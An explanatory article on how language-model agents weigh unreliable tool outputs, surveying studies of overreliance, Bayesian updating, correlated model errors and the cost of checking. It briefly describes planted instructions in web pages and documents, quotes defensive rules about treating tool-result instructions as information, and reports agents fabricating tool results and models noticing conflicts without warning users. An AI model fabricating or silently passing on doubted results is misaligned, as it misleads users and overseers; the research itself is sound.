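# How language-model agents should weigh simulated, unverified and untrusted tool outputs

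## What a tool output is and how it can mislead

A large language model on its own only produces text. It cannot look up today's temperature, run a program or open a patient's file, so developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a database query or a second language model. A language-model agent is a model that uses such tools in a loop, choosing a call, reading the result, and choosing again until it has an answer. The tool output is whatever the tool sends back into the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes its next words. Agents base their answers on these outputs, some of which are wrong. How much agents should rely on them is a separate question from how much they actually do.

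The loop became a standard design after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a Google model alternated between written thoughts, actions and observations. For factual questions, the model could take three actions through a simple Wikipedia interface: search for an entry, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. In a hand-labelled sample of answers to multi-step questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory alone and none when it had Wikipedia. But in 23% of the failures with Wikipedia, the search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover.

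### One turn of the loop

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a weather question as the example in its developer documentation. A user asks for the current weather in San Francisco, and then:

1. The developer's program sends the model the question together with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model works out that it needs a reading it does not have, and writes a structured request for the weather tool, with the location "San Francisco, CA" and the unit Celsius.
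3. The developer's program runs the lookup. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own".
4. The program appends the result to the conversation: "15 degrees".
5. The model reads the whole conversation again, now with "15 degrees" in it, and either requests another tool or writes its answer.

Yao and colleagues write the context at step *t* as *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the list of all observations and actions so far. The agent chooses its next action based only on that list. It sees the developer's description of the tool and the text the tool returned, but not the tool's code, the sensor behind it or the age of the reading.

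A tool result includes little information about its own origin or reliability. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format with the result's content, an identifier that ties it to the request, and an optional error flag. The format has no field for the source, the time of measurement or the tool's track record. A developer can add these to the content, but the model must then interpret them like any other text. The error flag helps when the weather service is down and the program detects the failure, but a missing flag means only that no failure was reported.

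### Ways an output can fail as evidence

A tool output such as "15 degrees" looks the same to the model whether it is right or wrong, and it can be wrong for quite different reasons. Each illustrative example below is paired with the same fault in a patient-record query.

| Failure | How "15 degrees" could come about | In a patient-record query |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error: a wrong result with no error message | A bug in the unit conversion | A dose in milligrams comes back as grams |
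| Stale or incomplete data | The reading is from last night | The medication list lacks the blood thinner that the patient began yesterday |
| Wrong entity | The reading is for San Francisco in Argentina | The record belongs to another patient with the same name |
| Simulated output: a stand-in produced it | A test program returns 15 for every city | A language model playing the record system makes up a plausible potassium level |
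| Fabricated output: no tool returned it | The call timed out and the agent wrote a number anyway | The agent reports "no interactions found" without having run the check |
| Planted content | Someone altered the web page that the tool reads | Someone slipped false text into an uploaded referral letter |

The rows overlap. Stale data, records for the wrong patient and simulated values usually arrive without warning too, so "silent error" partly describes the whole group. The narrower rows are still useful because each error is exposed by different information, such as a timestamp for a stale reading or a patient identifier for a wrong record. Fabrication is the easiest to catch from outside the agent, at least in principle, since a program can search the log of calls for a result that matches the agent's claim. Detecting planted content may require a second, independent source. By default,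 a tool result includes almost none of this information.

Some tools report failures in ordinary prose, which an agent can mistake for an answer. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes add-on software for agents, gives the example of a call that succeeds but returns "Service under maintenance" or "No results found". If an allergy query returns "No results found", it could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody filled in the field. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), on detecting silent failures, cites a worse case from a live system, where an agent treated a stored web error page as content and produced a confident analysis from it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

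*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for a correct tool output: the input must be accurate, the context must be correct and sufficient, and the tool itself must work. Input errors often produce an error message, as when a model types "15 x 58" into a calculator that expects "15 * 58", and the model can then fix the request. An input that is well-formed but has the wrong content is harder to notice, such as an ambiguous search query that returns pages about the wrong sense of a word. Context errors come from what the agent has not yet seen. For example, a household robot may plan badly because the object it needs is inside a closed cupboard. Tools can also fail on a perfect request, as when a database has gaps or an image-recognition model mistakes a tomato for an apple, and most of these failures produce no error message.

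The right repair depends on where the error began. Sun and colleagues divide repairs into refining (rewriting the input or adding context) and replacing (improving the tool or switching to another). An agent that blames its query when the real problem is an outdated database can keep rephrasing the query and get the same outdated answer each time.

They also don't count every inaccuracy as an error. If *o* is the output the agent received and *o*\* is the correct one, the output is an error worth acting on when the distance between them, *d*(*o*, *o*\*), exceeds a threshold ε, the point at which the final task begins to suffer. A robot sent to fetch an apple can tolerate a detector that mislabels the bread. A temperature reading that is off by one degree doesn't matter for choosing a jacket but may matter a lot for storing a vaccine. So whether a tool is reliable enough depends on what the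 agent will use it for.

### Authority and credibility

People often confuse a tool output's authority (whether the agent should follow any instructions in it) with its credibility (whether its statements are true).

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks sources of instructions by authority, from OpenAI's own fixed rules down through developers and users to tool messages, which are listed under "No Authority". If a web page contains a line asking language models to include a certain link in their replies, the model should leave the link out. The rule's title, "Ignore untrusted data by default", is a little misleading, because the model should treat instructions inside tool outputs as information, not ignore the outputs altogether. Users can give a tool output authority, sometimes implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding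 agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file.

No comparable ranking settles how credible a tool output is. In describing the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic says Claude should treat instructions in tool results and documents as information, never as commands it must follow. It also says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. A model can apply the rule about instructions without knowing anything about the world, but it has to estimate credibility separately for each source and sometimes for each result.

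A source can be credible without having authority over the agent, and the reverse is also true. A hospital's laboratory system may be the most credible source an agent has and still have no authority to tell it to email anybody. A user who is entitled to give instructions can be wrong about the date. False statements that contain no instructions are the troublesome case for safety. Suppose a web page gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 8 grams, twice the usual adult limit. An agent that takes no instructions from the page could still pass that number to a patient. The number would be just as wrong if the user had told the agent to rely on the page.

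OpenAI recommends that developers give the model enough information about each tool to judge its trustworthiness. This is sensible, because developers are the ones who have that information. The recommendation also implies that the model cannot get it from the output alone.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Overreliance means following a wrong tool output when the agent had the means to know better. An agent that searches for last night's football score has nothing else to go on, so if the search result is wrong, the agent will be wrong without having acted unreasonably. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore report two figures in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. When a tool output contains wrong content, the adoption rate is the share of runs in which that content appears in the final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only on items the model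 gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

The override rate is much better evidence of overreliance, but it isn't conclusive. If the answer to a question changes every few months, deferring to a fresh search result could still be the better policy, even though the model may already have the right answer.

The opposite failure is ignoring a correct output. It gets less attention, probably because it produces fewer alarming anecdotes, but it defeats the purpose of having the tool. Reducing one failure tends to increase the other, because the agent can judge an output only by how suspicious it looks, and some correct outputs look odd while some wrong ones look fine. If a developer makes the agent more suspicious across the board, it rejects more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

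Because most tools are right most of the time, an agent that screens their outputs for errors can reject more correct results than wrong ones. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 calls, and the agent rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the right ones. It discards 18 wrong results and 49 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent does next. A second lookup takes a little time, whereas falling back on the model's memory may replace a correct value with a guess. The agent can make fewer of these mistakes by getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, which usually takes evidence from outside the output. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for conflict between two tools or for inconsistency over repeated trials.

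### The broken calculator

A simple experiment by Sun and colleagues drew attention to these questions. They generated 300 equations, each with three whole numbers and two operations chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication. The equations had three levels of difficulty, with numbers between −20 and 20, −100 and 100, or −1,000 and 1,000. They showed five models each equation with a "calculator" result that was wrong in one of three ways. If the true answer was 25, the calculator might give 21 (a changed digit), 205 (a changed magnitude) or −25 (a flipped sign).

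In a separate test, they asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's result. They mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%.

| Model | Best score without a tool | With a correct calculator | With the broken calculator | Accept/reject accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% | 92% |
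| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% | 83% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 92% |

The two right-hand columns come from prompts with no warning about the tool and no worked examples. GPT-3.5 could usually tell a bad result from a good one when that was its only task, but with the broken calculator it answered fewer than a quarter of the equations correctly. Sun and colleagues found that models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Command-R may sometimes have ignored correct outputs, since it got about one equation in seven wrong even with the right answer printed in the prompt.

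The drop from the first column to the third somewhat overstates the loss, because the best scores without a tool mostly came from more elaborate prompts. In a fairer comparison, with step-by-step reasoning on both sides, GPT-3.5's score still falls a long way, from 79.7% to 46%. When the prompt also included worked examples, GPT-3.5 reached 87% despite the broken calculator and the loss disappeared, while Command-R fell to 11%. The models did overtrust the calculator, but how much depended heavily on the model and the prompt.

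The models tended to reject wrong answers that looked more different from the true answer as strings of characters, and the size of the numerical error mattered less. For a true answer of 123, 119 is close in value but differs in two digits, while −123 is far off in value but adds only one character. Rejections dropped sharply for every model once the true answer passed a million. Models also caught errors more often on equations they could solve themselves, although the larger models caught most errors even on equations they could not solve.

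The accept/reject test also shows the trade-off. Without a warning, the smaller models mostly erred by accepting wrong results. When Sun and colleagues added warnings or other cues that the tool might be wrong, those models rejected far more results, including correct ones. For Command-R, a two-sentence disclaimer raised overall accuracy only from 62% to 64%. Something similar happened when GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, two models that can read images, judged the output of an object detector for a simulated household robot. They rejected many outputs whose mistakes didn't affect the task, and did very badly on outputs with no mistakes.

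The calculator study did not test full agents. The researchers pasted the result into a single prompt, so the models could not repeat the calculation or consult a second tool, and all five models are now old. Later studies of full agents have found the same problem. Yang and colleagues gave 14 models web search, a sub-agent and a code executor. When the tools' outputs were plausibly corrupted, the average adoption rate exceeded one third for every tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which covers 1,920 trials in multi-step tasks, finds that detection still depends on whether the fault produces an explicit error.

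Full agents are also harder to score. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) separates agents that adopt a wrong result unchecked from agents that check it and adopt it anyway, and counts recovery as a third outcome. Recovery doesn't necessarily show that the agent suspected an error, because if the fault affects only one call, an ordinary retry can return clean data and lead to the right answer.

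## How far a tool output should change the agent's answer

Judging whether an agent trusts a tool too much or too little requires knowing how much trust the tool deserves. A tool output is evidence, and Bayes' rule specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Agents often lack some of the numbers the rule requires, but it still shows which facts about a tool matter and roughly how much.

### Bayes' rule with two possible answers

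The rule is simplest in terms of odds. An answer with a probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. When the agent reads a tool output, it should update as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the agent gave the answer before seeing the tool output. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting that output if the answer is correct, divided by the chance of getting it if the answer is incorrect.

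Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The agent gives B a probability of 0.20, and then a tool returns B. If the tool is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true, it returns B with probability 0.9 when B is correct and 0.1 when A is correct, so the likelihood ratio is 9. This raises the odds of B from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of about 0.69. The agent should now answer B, though it still has almost a one in three chance of being wrong.

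| What the agent reads | Likelihood ratio | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| B, from a tool that is right 90% of the time | 9 | 0.69 |
| B, from a tool that is right 60% of the time | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| B, from a placeholder that returns B to every query | 1 | 0.20 |
| B, from two independent tools that are each right 90% of the time | 81 | 0.95 |
| B twice, from the same call to one deterministic 90% tool | 9 | 0.69 |

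The placeholder returns B whether or not B is true, so it should not change the agent's answer. Neither should a potassium level made up by a language model that simulates a patient-record system. The invented number will often be close to the real one because most patients have normal potassium, but the agent already knew that. The likelihood ratio should reflect only what the output adds to the agent's existing knowledge.

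In this two-answer case, the agent should switch to the tool's answer only if the tool's accuracy on this kind of question is higher than the agent's own well-founded confidence. An agent that is 80% sure of A should follow a 90% accurate tool but not a 60% accurate one. If it is 95% sure of A, it should keep A even when the 90% accurate tool disagrees, although its confidence should fall to 68%.

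Using a tool sometimes changes a model's correct answer to a wrong one, even when the model's own support for the correct answer was stronger than the support expected after tool use. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated both levels of support and compared answers to the same questions with and without Python and Wikipedia. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, when the model's own support was no stronger than the expected support, tools raised the probability of the correct answer by 23 percentage points on average, and only 0.5% of cases went from right to wrong. When its own support was stronger, tools lowered that probability by 11 points, and 15.2% of cases went from right to wrong. Some of this is unavoidable, because an answer that starts near certainty has little room to improve. But randomly reassigning the changes among questions gave a right-to-wrong rate of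 only 6%, or 10% when questions were matched by dataset and difficulty.

A model can abandon a correct answer even when the tool output is correct. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which combined two equivalent expressions. Python confirmed that they were equal, and the model then switched to an option that listed only the number.

Zhao and colleagues derive a stricter rule from their model than the one above. Under their rule, an agent should give the tool no weight when its own support for the correct answer is already at least as strong as the support it can expect after reading the output. Bayes' rule never gives an informative output zero weight. The two rules differ because Zhao and colleagues start from the agent's belief after it has read the output, including any misreading, and ask how much of that belief to adopt. An agent cannot apply their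 rule directly because it would need to know which answer is correct.

### Agreement between tools

A second 90% tool that also returns B should raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.95, but only if the two tools make their errors independently. Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* states this condition exactly in its model of partly reliable sources, which requires that, once the truth about a claim is fixed, the chance that a source reports the claim does not depend on what the other sources report. Two search engines that index the same mistaken web page violate this condition. Repeating a deterministic call is the extreme case, because the first result determines the second.

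In their model, a source reports a claim with probability *p* if it is true and *q* if it is false. The ratio *x* = *q*/*p* is 0 for a perfect source and 1 for what they call a randomizer, which decides by flipping a coin. If *n* independent sources with the same *x* all report a claim whose prior probability is *a*, its new probability is *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*ⁿ). With *a* = 0.2 and *x* = 1/9, this gives 0.69 for one source and 0.95 for two, as in the table.

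The model also covers partial agreement between sources. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a search for a body in Tokyo on a map of 100 equally likely squares. One witness points to squares 41–60 and another to squares 51–70. The reports overlap in ten squares, and if *x* is again 1/9, the body is in the overlap with probability 0.76. If the witnesses instead point to squares 50–60 and 51–61, the overlap is still ten squares, but the probability is 0.88. An agent with two tool outputs should likewise trust a match between narrow, nearly identical answers more than an overlap between vague ones.

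Agreement between language models is weak corroboration because their errors are correlated, which matters when an agent's second tool is another model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and checked the choices against trusted labels. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges by the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

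If the errors of the two 90% tools in the example also had a correlation of 0.56, the tools would both be wrong about 6% of the time instead of 1%, and their agreement would raise B to 0.78 instead of 0.95.

Getting a second opinion from a better model, or from another company's model, doesn't reliably help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate, and more accurate models made more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds the same problem in rough numerical estimates. One model's repeated answers scatter independently around its average, but different models' averages tend to miss in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme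 values. Averaging more answers therefore removes the random scatter but not the shared error. A lookup in the original database is probably better corroboration than a second model's opinion.

### What the agent needs to know

The 90% in the example has to be the tool's accuracy for this kind of query. An overall average can mislead, since a search engine may be excellent on capital cities and poor on last week's drug recalls. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people rely on machines, defines calibration as the match between trust and a system's capability, and resolution as how finely trust varies with differences in capability. An agent that moved B to 0.5 after a result from either the 90% or the 60% tool would have poor resolution. Trust has functional specificity if it varies between a system's functions, and temporal specificity if it follows changes in performance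 over time. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew's trust may well have been right for the system's long-term average, but it was too high after the malfunction.

Agents have few ways to learn these error rates during a task. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that a code interpreter at least reports syntax errors and crashes, while a web search nearly always returns something, whether or not it is relevant or true.

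If the agent knows only that a tool is better than a coin flip and less than perfect, Bovens and Hartmann suggest averaging the result over all such sources. In the example, this puts B at 0.40. That figure is slightly too high, because a surprising report is a reason to suspect the source. Averaging *p* and *q* before applying Bayes' rule gives 0.33. Either way, an agent that is 80% sure of A should become less confident after one output from a tool of unknown quality, but should not change its answer.

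The agent's prior also has to be realistic. If the agent is 99% sure of A but right only 80% of the time in such cases, a report of B from the 90% accurate tool will raise its probability for B to just 0.08, and it will wrongly ignore the report. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found an average gap of 0.62 between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy on questions about obscure facts. A correction fitted on other questions with known answers cut the gap to 0.03.

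The arithmetic is a smaller obstacle for recent models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models experimental results about fictional proteins and every probability needed to interpret them. The models updated badly without a reasoning mode, but recent ones came close to the exact answer with it. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro did well only once it could run code. This is good evidence that models can apply the rule when given the probabilities, but agents rarely get their tools' error rates.

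### When to check and when to abstain

An agent that is unsure about an output can look for more evidence, but each extra call takes time and money. Ding and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether to search. If a search would make the answer right with probability 0.80, and searching reduces the value of a right answer by a tenth, then searching is worth 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. The agent should search only if its chance of being right from memory is below 0.72.

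How much to check also depends on what happens if the agent is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use the example of an agent about to ship a parcel to a stored address. The same reasoning applies to an address that a tool has just returned. The agent can proceed, verify the address first, or abstain. Here is a version with invented numbers:

- The address is wrong with probability 0.05.
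- A check costs £1 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time.
- Abstaining costs £10, because a member of staff has to deal with the order.
- Shipping to the wrong address loses the value of the parcel.

If the agent verifies, it ships when the check confirms the address and abstains otherwise. The expected costs are:

| Value of the parcel | Proceed | Verify first | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
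| £20 | £1.00 | £2.50 | £10 | Proceed |
| £1,000 | £50 | £7.40 | £10 | Verify |
| £5,000 | £250 | £27.40 | £10 | Abstain |

The agent should switch from proceeding to verifying at a value of about £53, and from verifying to abstaining at about £1,520, even though its confidence in the address stays the same. So no single level of confidence is enough for every action.

Even a free check would be pointless for the £20 parcel. A negative result would raise the chance of a wrong address to 32%, for an expected loss of £6.43, and shipping would still be cheaper than abstaining. Wang and colleagues state the general principle that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. The check isn't good enough for the £5,000 parcel, because a positive result still leaves a 0.6% chance that the address is wrong, for an expected loss of £29. A perfect check, such as a call to the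 customer, would make verifying the best choice at any higher value.

They built this reasoning into a program that approves or blocks an agent's actions. In a simulated environment, the program spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and let the agent proceed in 44% of cases, compared with 39% under the fixed policy. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to questions an agent might ask its user, and report that their method matches or beats the best hand-tuned rules in four domains.

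*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that look for false citations, reports that a check by a language model costs about a hundred times as much as a rule-based one. It concludes that model-based checks are worthwhile mainly where errors are common enough to keep the share of false alarms low, or where a person reviews the alarms.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

An agent that weighed its tools correctly should do at least as well on average with them as without them, since it could always ignore what they return. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether agents manage this. They ran the same agent with the same prompt, actions and settings under three conditions, changing only the text its tools returned. In the clean condition, the agent received faithful results. In the shuffled condition, it received off-target paragraphs instead of the evidence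 it had requested. In the no-feedback condition, it could still make calls but received no evidence, so it had to rely on what it already knew.

The main tests were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, and FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim. The agent had up to eight steps to search a Wikipedia-like collection and answer. A small third test used a calculator on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for HotpotQA and accuracy for the other two. In the calculator test, the last score column shows scores when the calculator's results were shifted by roughly 10%.

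| Task and model | Clean | No feedback | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, agents scored lower with misleading feedback than with none. The middle column separates two losses within the drop from clean to misleading results. Any agent loses the tool's help when the tool stops working, however sensibly the agent behaves. Only the further drop below the no-feedback score is harm from the misleading results. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both fall by about 40 points in total, but the harm is only 2.8 points for Llama, compared with 17.6 for Qwen. Llama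 scored so low without the tool that its score could hardly fall further. For GPT-4o, the harm is 49.9 points out of a total drop of 63.

If the tool is either faithful or misleading throughout each question, the same numbers imply that Qwen2.5-7B benefits from the tool only when it is faithful on at least 44% of HotpotQA questions. For GPT-4o, the more knowledgeable model, the threshold is 79%.

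A weak search tool doesn't explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues made the clean search return the correct supporting pages, Qwen2.5-7B's clean score rose to 54.9 while the other two barely moved. The result also doesn't depend on absurd evidence. With wrong but related pages from the same question's material, Qwen scored 9.5, far below its 22.3 with no feedback. Asking the agent to write a plan first didn't help.

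However, the misleading results had to persist to have this effect. When only the first search went wrong, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1. GPT-4o was also much more robust to a single bad result than to a series of them. This is somewhat reassuring for tools with occasional faults, but not for an outdated database that returns the same wrong value every time.

Unlike adoption and override rates, these scores don't measure how often the agents believed what they read. An agent that gave up without answering would score about the same as one that gave a confident wrong answer. Unanswered questions probably account for part of the collapse, since GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 steps with shuffled results. The samples are also small (100 questions for GPT-4o and for the calculator), and the models are several generations old. The drops may be larger or smaller for current agents, but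 the case for including a no-feedback condition doesn't depend on their exact size.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple fixes on HotpotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% of results corrupted. Warning the agent that feedback might be unreliable raised scores by 1 to 6 points. The other fix drew two results for each query and withheld both from the agent unless they were similar. It blocked every corrupted result, but raised Qwen's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by up to 4.8.

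They attribute this to what the agent has left after the filter removes a result. At 70% corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 28 percentage points on questions it could usually answer from memory, and lowered it by about 3 points on those it couldn't, a drop that could be chance. At that level, the filter accepted only 106 of 1,279 results, although roughly 380 should have been faithful, so it must have discarded most of the good evidence. Drawing two results also helps only if a fault can affect one without affecting the other. The faulty calculator returned the same wrong number every time the agent repeated a calculation, so a filter of this kind would have accepted it.

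## How often agents adopt wrong tool outputs

Researchers can test whether agents believe wrong tool outputs by planting a specific wrong answer in one and checking whether it reaches the user. Yang and colleagues at Seoul National University did this in September 2026 with 14 models and three tools. On average, agents repeated 68% of the plausible errors they encountered in web search, and 56% when they could answer the question correctly without searching.

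### Three corrupted tools

Each tool had its own task and its own kinds of error.

| Tool | Task | Plausible error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A value that used to be right or is easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor | The answer to an unrelated question ("11" as chancellor), or an invention ("Teslan Fengrave") |
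| Sub-agent, a second language model that summarises documents | Summaries of 45 research papers and novels | A false claim in place of a headline claim, such as a famous paper on "attention" proposing convolution instead | A false claim on top of an accurate summary |
| Code executor, which runs the agent's programs | 300 arithmetic problems | Numbers 1.01 to 2 times too large or too small | Numbers 2.01 to 101 times too large or too small |

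The search agents wrote their own queries. Another language model rewrote the results to make the wrong value fit the surrounding text. Each question had one fixed wrong answer, so an agent that searched again usually got the same error. The sub-agent returned its summary without the source text, and calling it again returned the same summary. For half the arithmetic problems, the researchers also flipped the sign of the result.

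A language model judged whether each search answer or summary had adopted the error. It agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 search answers and on 94.4% of 126 summaries. The summary results are less certain because the 94.4% excludes another 29 summaries, each of which the annotators gave three different labels.

### What the agents passed on

| Average over 14 models | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
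|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Plausible error: adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Plausible error: override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Unrelated answer, added claim or large numerical error: adoption rate | 12.6% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| The same errors: override rate | 6.6% | 19.9% | 22.7% |
| Invented answer: adoption rate | 36.9% | – | – |
| Invented answer: override rate | 26.8% | – | – |

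The averages don't show how much the models differed. Adoption of plausible search errors ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. With the code executor, the range was 4.9% to 60.4%. No model resisted errors from all three tools. For example, Muse Glimmer had the lowest rate with the code executor but adopted 67.7% of the plausible search errors.

Agents adopted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated ones. They probably checked whether an answer was of the right type more reliably than whether it was real: "Teslan Fengrave" looks like a chancellor's name, but "11" does not. The sub-agent's 27.3% adoption rate is easier to excuse than the code executor's 24.5%, because a false claim added to a good summary can be quite believable.

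These rates apply only once an error has reached the agent. If a search tool made plausible errors in 2% of lookups and the agent adopted 68% of them, about 1.4% of answers would contain a wrong value.

Tool errors that weren't designed to be believable may also do less harm. *ToolGate* (2026) examines agents that use tools to answer questions about images. When an agent had the right answer before the call and the tool output was wrong, the agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). These agents could also still see the image.

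### Errors the agents could have caught

The override rate is the fairer test of overreliance. In search, knowing the answer protected the agents only a little. The averages imply that they adopted wrong outputs on roughly 80% of the questions they couldn't answer alone, compared with 56% of those they could.

The risk that an agent's own knowledge is out of date explains little of this. When Yang and colleagues grouped the questions by how quickly their answers change, adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for fast-changing ones. But the override rate was similar for the two groups, at 53.9% and 56.1%. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but didn't orbit.

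Agents usually caught the code executor's errors when they were obvious. The executor's wrong number overrode the agent's own answer 50.9% of the time when it had the right sign, compared with 15.5% when the sign was flipped. The rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.7% for logarithms. The GPT models solved 85–94% of the problems on their own, but adopted the executor's errors on 49–60% of the problems they could solve. They apparently didn't redo the working once they had a result. The prompt told agents to use the executor, so they were partly following instructions when they reported its number.

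The sub-agent's override rate is weaker evidence. It was 49.4% for papers published after the models' training data ended, but a model that seems to know the main claim of such a paper has probably guessed it from the title, and it is reasonable to follow a report over a guess.

### Harder tasks and frontier models

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with plausible errors on harder tasks.

| Task | Tool | Models | Adoption rate | Override rate |
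|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need two to four linked facts | Search | 3 | 58.9% | 47.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions about long texts | Sub-agent | 7 | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Word problems with awkward numbers | Code executor | 7 | 21.5% | 21.4% |

The 91.9% figure overstates the problem. Without the sub-agent's report, the models got 40.3% of these questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of the answers they "knew" must have been lucky guesses. With a correct report, they got 99.2% right. An agent in that position should nearly always follow the report.

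Another test combined two tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact, convert it to a number using a table, and do a calculation. They got over 98% of the 54 tasks right when both tools' outputs were correct and 20% to 26% when both were wrong. The override rate was about half or higher for each tool, so errors at either step often reached the final answer.

Most models in the main set are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger ones on a subset of 90 search questions, again with plausible errors.

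| Model | Accuracy without search | Adoption rate | Override rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% (23.5–50.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% (13.6–54.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% (25.6–54.3) |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% (23.8–46.8) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the four models. Each model had only one attempt without search, so a lucky answer could count as knowledge. The override rates are lower than the main set's 56.4% average, although Gemini 3.7 Flash had an even lower rate on the full set, at 21.3%. The test doesn't cover any model released since September 2026.

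The problem predates agents. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how models respond when a passage in the prompt conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give. When the model was right and the passage wrong, Claude Opus followed the passage 31.3% of the time and GPT-4o 60.8%. When the passage was right and the model wrong, both followed it about 90% of the time. Claude Opus therefore rejected far more wrong passages without rejecting more correct ones, which a model cannot do just by being more suspicious of every passage. The tests differ too much to measure a trend, but the override rates of the 2026 frontier models are no lower than Claude Opus's in 2024.

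### Noticing an error without reporting it

Agents often show signs of doubt about a wrong output but pass it on anyway. Yang and colleagues found that agents tended to make more tool calls when results were corrupted, and nearly every model did so with the code executor.

The reasoning that some models write before answering is more direct evidence, and two Qwen models make it fully available. When these models adopted a wrong number from the code executor, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73% of the time. For search, the figures were 50–59% and 18–29%. These figures may overstate how often the models recognized the error, because a remark about rounding or formatting could count as a conflict, and a model could mention the correct value without endorsing it.

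The GPT models' reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4–15% of such runs. OpenAI doesn't provide the full reasoning, so the rate may be low because the models expressed fewer doubts or because the summaries left them out. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27 of 43 readable summaries from search runs mentioned a conflict, but none of the 43 answers warned the user.

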